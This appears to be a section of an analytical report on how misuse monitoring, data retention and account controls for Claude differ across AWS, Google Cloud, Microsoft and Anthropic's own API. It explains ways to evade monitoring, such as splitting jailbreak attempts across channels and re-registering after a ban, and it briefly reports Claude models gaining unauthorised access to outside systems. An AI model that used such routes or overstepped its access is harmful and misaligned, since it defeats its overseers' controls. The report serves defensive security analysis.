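Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived on Bedrock in June with different rules. Customers had to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). By late October, AWS had taken over storage and review for Fable and no longer sent the text to Anthropic, so an investigator would now need to request that evidence from AWS.

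Google Cloud's current guide, dated 23 November, states that customers who use Fable 5 must share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, but Anthropic's December guide states that the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Google's passage may date from the earlier policy, since it mentions Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not their successors. Alternatively, both pages may be correct if Anthropic can analyse the data without moving it. A hospital that has promised its patients not to send their records to a third company would need a written answer before using Fable on Google Cloud.

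Anthropic requires sellers to keep prompts for at least 30 days, while AWS and Google promise customers to keep them for up to 30 days. AWS and Google can meet both terms only by keeping prompts for exactly 30 days. If AWS deleted them after ten days, for example, it would break Anthropic's rule.

In Foundry, Anthropic keeps flagged prompts and answers for its own review. With the "Hosted on Azure" option, it stores them on Azure but keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems.

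Some customers can currently use Fable without any retention. On Bedrock, this exemption ends on 31 December for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that Anthropic announced in September. It lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks will look for misuse, including signs of stolen credentials, and send any alerts to the customer.

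Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* warns that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The exemption therefore makes theft harder to notice at exempt companies. These are likely to include banks and other regulated companies, whose accounts may be especially valuable to a thief. Anthropic's real-time safety checks still apply to exempt companies, but those checks look for harmful requests, and a thief may send harmless ones.

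### Banned on one channel, unknown on the next

A reseller banned from Anthropic's own API could open an AWS account under another name and buy Claude on Bedrock. AWS would see a new customer. Anthropic doesn't receive the prompts and may not know who sent them. None of these guides describes a shared list of banned customers, though the companies may exchange names privately.

Anthropic has a better chance of recognising the reseller on Foundry, because Microsoft shares customers' contact details and usage with the model's developer. Anthropic could compare these with its records of banned accounts. A reseller who uses a false identity might still get through, as many did on Anthropic's own service.

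Anthropic creates a new organisation for each customer who signs up for Claude Platform on AWS, even if the customer already has one on Anthropic's own API. Anthropic runs both services, so it is well placed to link the two organisations, but it doesn't specify in its guide whether a ban on one applies to the other.

Dividing the monitoring between companies also makes some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If the attacker splits them evenly across the four channels, AWS sees only a quarter of them, while Anthropic sees at least half because it monitors both its own API and Foundry. Distillation also becomes harder to detect, since Anthropic detected it by comparing many accounts.

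Anthropic states that its policies apply to Covered Models on every platform and that its enforcement systems cover all traffic. It doesn't receive the text on Bedrock, so it presumably depends on AWS to enforce the policies there.

### OpenAI's models on the same clouds

Microsoft treats OpenAI's models differently from Claude. Microsoft says it sells them as "Azure Direct Models", so its own data terms apply and it stores and processes data to monitor for misuse. A customer who uses both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable in Foundry may therefore have to deal with two companies after one stolen login.

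Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that OpenAI also announced a system in August, called Private Safety Processing, for monitoring its models without keeping prompts. Google Cloud's November rules cover OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models too, so Google evidently sells them or is preparing to.

| Where the customer buys the model | Who monitors misuse | What the company keeps |
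|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI (Aug) | No prompts or answers under Private Safety Processing (Aug) |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft (2026) | Data for misuse monitoring; period not stated (2026) |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS (Nov) | Flagged requests and answers, up to 30 days (Nov) |
| Google Cloud | Google and OpenAI (Nov) | All requests and answers for the listed models, up to 30 days (Nov) |

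The difference between Bedrock and Google Cloud matters most for misuse in which each request looks harmless on its own. If someone used a stolen account to collect thousands of ordinary-looking answers for distillation, Google would keep every exchange for up to 30 days. AWS would keep only the exchanges its classifiers had flagged, which might be very few. However, AWS keeps every exchange with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so the evidence it holds depends on which model was used.

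### What the guides can't show

A guide describes the settings available to customers but not how many customers use them. To learn how well companies are protected, researchers would have to collect the settings those companies actually use.

The guides also contain mistakes. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* gives Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose prompts AWS keeps, but the October version gives it as an example of one whose prompts AWS doesn't keep, whatever the customer's settings. In both versions, AWS promises that nothing has changed for models older than Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 is one of those models. AWS may have corrected a mistake in the example, or it may have changed the rule without updating the promise.

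Finding out how well a control works takes a test, like Leon's test of deleted Google keys, because even an accurate description doesn't show it. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of misuse monitoring across the clouds that sell Claude. With the companies' permission, researchers could open an account on each cloud and send the same test requests. They could then compare which requests the classifiers flagged, how soon anyone contacted the account holder, and whether a suspension on one cloud affected the others.

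The companies could answer some of these questions without a test. AWS and Google both write that they may suspend customers who break the rules, but their guides don't list how many they have suspended for misusing Claude or how long it took to suspend them.

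## Attempts to hold several clouds to one security standard

If the insurer buys Claude from both Anthropic and AWS and wants the two services to be equally secure, it could ask for identical settings, such as a 90-day limit on every key. Anyone can check those against a list, but the services don't offer the same settings. For example, Anthropic's own API has a spending cap that Claude Platform on AWS lacks. Settings can differ even within one cloud, because AWS applies a data retention choice on Bedrock to one region at a time.

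The insurer could instead ask for equivalent protection, which lets each service reach the same goal in its own way. For example, software that disables a key when its use suddenly jumps might make up for a missing spending cap. This approach is more realistic, but somebody has to judge whether the substitute is good enough.

The most demanding kind of consistency is for a given attack to fail equally often on every channel. Customers probably care most about this kind. Only tests can establish it, because two channels with matching settings may still respond differently.

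### Why the weakest channel matters most

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt on each of three channels, with a 2% chance of success on two of them and 10% on the third. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.90, or 86.4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 13.6%. Halving the 10% chance reduces the overall chance to 8.8%, while halving one of the 2% chances reduces it only to 12.7%.

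An attacker who learns which channel is weakest can skip the others and keep trying that one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 18% if each has a 2% chance.

In practice, attempts on different channels often aren't independent. The channels serve the same model, so a prompt that gets past the model's training on one may well work on another. At the extreme, every attempt that works on a strong channel also works on the weak one:

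| | Independent attempts | Fully overlapping successes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds, as things stand | 13.6% | 10% |
| After halving the 10% | 8.8% | 5% |
| After halving one of the 2% figures | 12.7% | 10% |
| All three succeed, as things stand | 0.004% | 2% |

Overlap strengthens the case for fixing the weakest channel, but it also raises the chance of a total loss from one in 25,000 to one in 50. Any remedy that makes the channels depend on the same thing, such as one login system or one gateway, carries this risk. A link between channels can also help the defender if a failed attempt on one alerts the companies running the others.

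The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on its own human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million unfiltered exchanges, a figure that does not measure how many were harmful. Anyone who stole one of their logins would have avoided the classifiers completely, however well they worked for the public.

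### A common minimum in contracts

A model developer can require cloud providers to follow common rules as a condition of selling its models. Anthropic's rules for Covered Models were at first nearly identical on every cloud. In August, Anthropic ruled out zero data retention on every platform that offered those models, including platforms run by other companies.

AWS enforced the rule in software by blocking Bedrock requests to Fable 5 that did not use the required retention setting. This is more reliable than a contract clause because it works even if the customer never reads the terms.

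Anthropic has since moved from identical rules towards equivalent ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data themselves, entered public beta in November.

Anthropic promises "equivalent controls" on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. Two customers under the same rule can therefore have quite different arrangements.

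Customers can also get different protection from the same software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the system sends its alerts to the customer, who has to find staff to deal with them. A bank with a security team on duty all night may revoke a stolen key within minutes, while a smaller company may not read a weekend alert until Monday. The same article notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long a stretch of traffic the software analyses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far apart a thief would have to space requests to avoid detection.

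Alerting only the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim, but it works badly if the culprit is an insider on the team that receives the alerts.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in third-party environments, Anthropic also asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. These commitments cover testers rather than clouds, but they address the same problem, that a developer's safeguards may not be in force on someone else's system.

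### One login system for every cloud

A customer can remove some of the differences itself by connecting every cloud to one identity service. Employees then sign in the same way everywhere, and when one leaves, the company closes a single account instead of one on each cloud. Programs can use workload identity federation to get short-lived tokens from each cloud that supports it.

The identity service establishes who someone is, but each cloud has its own rules for what that person may do. If the insurer wants its analysts to use Claude without being able to create API keys, it has to write that rule separately for Anthropic's workspaces, AWS's permissions and Microsoft's roles. A mistake in any of them makes access through that cloud less secure. A forgotten API key is also a weakness, because it works without going through the identity service.

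A shared login also creates the overlap in the table above, because a thief who takes over an employee's session with the identity service may be able to enter every cloud the employee uses. Requiring a fresh login before anyone creates a key or enables a model would limit the damage. A shared login is probably still worth using for most companies, because many of the known thefts began with old credentials that nobody was managing.

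### One gateway, and a proposal to seal it

A gateway in front of several clouds lets a company apply one budget, one list of approved models and one form of logging to all of them. It can't control requests that go directly to a cloud. An intruder who takes over the gateway can also steal the keys to all the clouds behind it, as the LiteLLM attacks showed.

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a gateway called AEGIS whose operator can't read or change the traffic. It works like this:

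1. The code that handles prompts and answers runs inside an enclave, a part of the processor that even the machine's operating system can't read. Login checks, choice of provider account and billing stay outside.
2. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, containing a fingerprint of the exact code in the enclave and tied to the current connection.
3. A small program on the user's side compares the fingerprint with the expected one and sends the prompt only if they match.
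4. The enclave forwards the text unchanged to a provider address fixed in its code, then returns the answer. The operator sees token counts and timing but not the text.

AEGIS doesn't require model companies to change anything, because they receive an ordinary request. The researchers tested four kinds of attack by a malicious operator, including rewriting an agent's commands and copying secrets from prompts. All four succeeded against an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked them. It added about six milliseconds to each request.

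An attestation proves which code is running but not that the code is harmless, so someone has to inspect it first. The trusted part has only 851 lines, which makes inspection practical. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

AEGIS protects prompts much better than it protects provider keys. The untrusted part of the machine still stores the keys and passes one to the enclave for each request. Malware like that in the October LiteLLM release, which copied keys from the gateway's database, could presumably still steal them. The design also assumes an honest model company and sound hardware, and its threat model excludes physical attacks on the enclave.

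One reason to have a gateway is to record prompts centrally and filter them for misuse. A sealed gateway can't do this because its operator can't read the prompts, so the company would need to log and filter them on its users' machines. AEGIS is therefore better suited to a customer who distrusts the gateway's operator than to a company that wants to supervise its staff's use of several clouds.

### Tools that compare settings

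Posture management tools read the settings of a company's cloud accounts and compare them with its rules. A 90-day limit on key lifetime requires a separate check for each type of key, and the tools have to check data retention on Bedrock in every region. They repeat the checks regularly, so they can catch a setting that someone changed and forgot to change back.

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to do something similar for its own cloud environments. Its plans, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, included setting internal standards, auditing the environments regularly and promptly fixing any gaps.

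A shared list of controls makes it easier to write rules for several clouds. One candidate is the AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Version 1.1 of the matrix divides responsibility for 247 controls, according to the Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026).

These tools are good at finding mistakes, but they can't add a control that a cloud doesn't offer. They can also report that a setting is on when it doesn't have the intended effect. For example, a tool might report that prompt logging is on in Google Cloud, even though the feature may not record requests to the newest Claude models.

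### Sharing signs of abuse

After Anthropic bans a reseller, AWS could recognise it by a payment card, an internet address or a pattern of requests, but only if Anthropic has shared that detail. Public reports are the least controversial way to share this information. Anthropic hopes that its September report will help other developers recognise similar patterns. But a public report may appear months after a campaign, and it can't include customers' payment details. Sharing privately could be much faster. In October 2024, Anthropic was developing a process for sharing threat intelligence with partners.

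The case for sharing is that misuse is harder to detect when it is spread across companies. Anthropic similarly argues for keeping prompts because some misuse shows up only across many sessions and accounts. That reasoning supports keeping some data for some time, but Help Net Security observes that Anthropic hasn't argued that 30 days in particular is necessary.

Customers have serious privacy objections. Companies told Anthropic that they must notify their own customers and change contracts whenever another firm holds their data. Some handle legal documents or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. Sending prompts to several competing clouds would make these problems much worse. Sharing only account details is less intrusive, but it still reveals that a company uses a service and is under suspicion.

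The competition objection arises because AWS, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sell to many of the same customers. A shared database could reveal who buys from whom, and a joint blacklist could shut out a lawful reseller that was really listed for charging less. Competition law generally treats with suspicion any agreement between rivals not to serve someone.

Wrongful bans would also do more damage. Suppose each of four companies wrongly bans one in 1,000 of its honest customers a year, and each automatically copies the others' bans. An honest customer of all four would have about a four in 1,000 chance of being banned each year, and a ban would cut them off from all four services at once.

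A narrower arrangement would answer most of these objections. Companies could share only the details of accounts with confirmed fraud, delete them after a fixed period and let customers appeal. A match would lead to a closer check rather than an automatic ban. This would be slower, but would still make it harder for a banned reseller to start again on another cloud.

### What policies and laws require

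Anthropic once had an explicit rule for models hosted on other companies' platforms. It was in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a version of Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy set requirements called the ASL-3 standards for Anthropic's more dangerous models. Anthropic had to document how these models would meet the standards "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". The rule appeared in both the standard against misuse, which would cover misuse through a stolen customer key, and the standard against theft of model weights.

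This required equivalent protection but allowed the partner to use different safeguards. Anthropic already knew that this would be difficult, and its October 2024 plans listed "cross-platform consistency" among the areas that needed more research.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, no longer contains the rule. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, including classifiers and access controls. An officer must also review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that covers all its publicly deployed models and describes their safeguards. A difference in security between two clouds therefore doesn't in itself break the policy, but Anthropic should report any that significantly affects catastrophic risk.

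The new version is weaker as written, since Anthropic no longer has to document the safeguards in each partner's environment. But the old rule didn't guarantee consistency either. The contractors' unfiltered access began in May 2025, the month version 2.2 took effect, though the rule may not have applied because Anthropic might not have counted its own feedback platforms as a partner's environment. Anthropic later disclosed the gap in the kind of report the new version requires.

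In its broader rewrite of the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. This argument resembles the weakest-channel calculation. It also suggests a limit to what consistent security across clouds can achieve, because an attacker who finds Claude well protected everywhere can turn to another developer's model.

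Amazon develops AI models and also runs a cloud business. Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, it won't publicly deploy a model with dangerous enough capabilities without appropriate safeguards. The framework concerns risks from the models Amazon develops, so this promise doesn't clearly extend to Claude on Bedrock.

Company frameworks like these have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law leaves developers flexibility in how they implement their safeguards, as Anthropic explains, so it doesn't give the clouds a common list of settings.

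Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to adequate protection against unauthorised access and model theft. The chapter's detailed measures mostly concern model weights, however, which a thief using a customer's API key does not access.

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It defines the outcomes an organisation should achieve but does not specify which company should achieve them, according to CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026).

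### Who should answer for a stolen key

CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, wrote its framework to settle that question. It describes a familiar cycle after an incident, in which the model developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames the customer, and the customer's programmers blame the model. Its remedy is to have exactly one accountable party for each activity. These are four of its assignments:

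| Activity | Model developer | Cloud platform | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and access management | Not involved | Responsible | Accountable |
| Content filtering | Accountable | Support | Responsible |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Not involved |
| Computing infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Not involved |

In tables like this, the responsible party usually does the work, and the accountable party answers for the result.

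Misuse of a stolen key can fall under more than one row. If a thief uses the insurer's Bedrock key to run up a bill, the insurer is accountable under the first row. If the thief asks for help with a weapon, Anthropic is accountable under the second row for filtering the request. But AWS runs the classifiers on Bedrock and no longer sends Anthropic the prompts, so Anthropic would be accountable for a result it can't observe. For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI also departs from its own principle and has two companies share accountability.

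Each party can reasonably argue that the others should do more. Cloud companies and developers point out that only the customer can decide who gets a key and whether a program still needs it. An older version of Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock made customers responsible for securing their AWS accounts and required them to report intruders promptly. Those terms also stated that Anthropic was not responsible for Bedrock.

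Customers can reply that they don't choose the defaults. A customer such as an insurer can't make AWS update its budget figures faster, and may not know that prompt logging is off until it needs the log. Cloud companies can argue that they don't know a new model's dangers as well as the company that trained and tested it. That developer may know which requests are most dangerous but not be able to see them on another company's servers.

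The fairest division of security duties gives each one to the company that can carry it out most easily. Customers would remove old keys and limit what the remaining ones can do. Cloud companies would offer short-lived credentials, useful logs and working spending caps by default, because one such change protects thousands of customers. Developers would set the minimum protection for each model, test it on every channel and stop selling through any channel that repeatedly fails. Whoever first noticed signs of theft would have to tell the customer, even if someone else was accountable for the breach.

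A company may not carry out the security duties it is assigned. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that AI services need independent audits like SOC 2, in which an outside auditor examines a service provider's controls. It calls for evidence at each point where responsibility passes from one company to another. For a hosted model, an auditor could check whether the cloud keeps prompts for as long as the developer requires, and whether an alert about a stolen key reaches someone who can revoke it. The audit would be more useful if it also included the same simulated attacks on every channel, since a company's channel can pass a review of its settings and still be the weakest.
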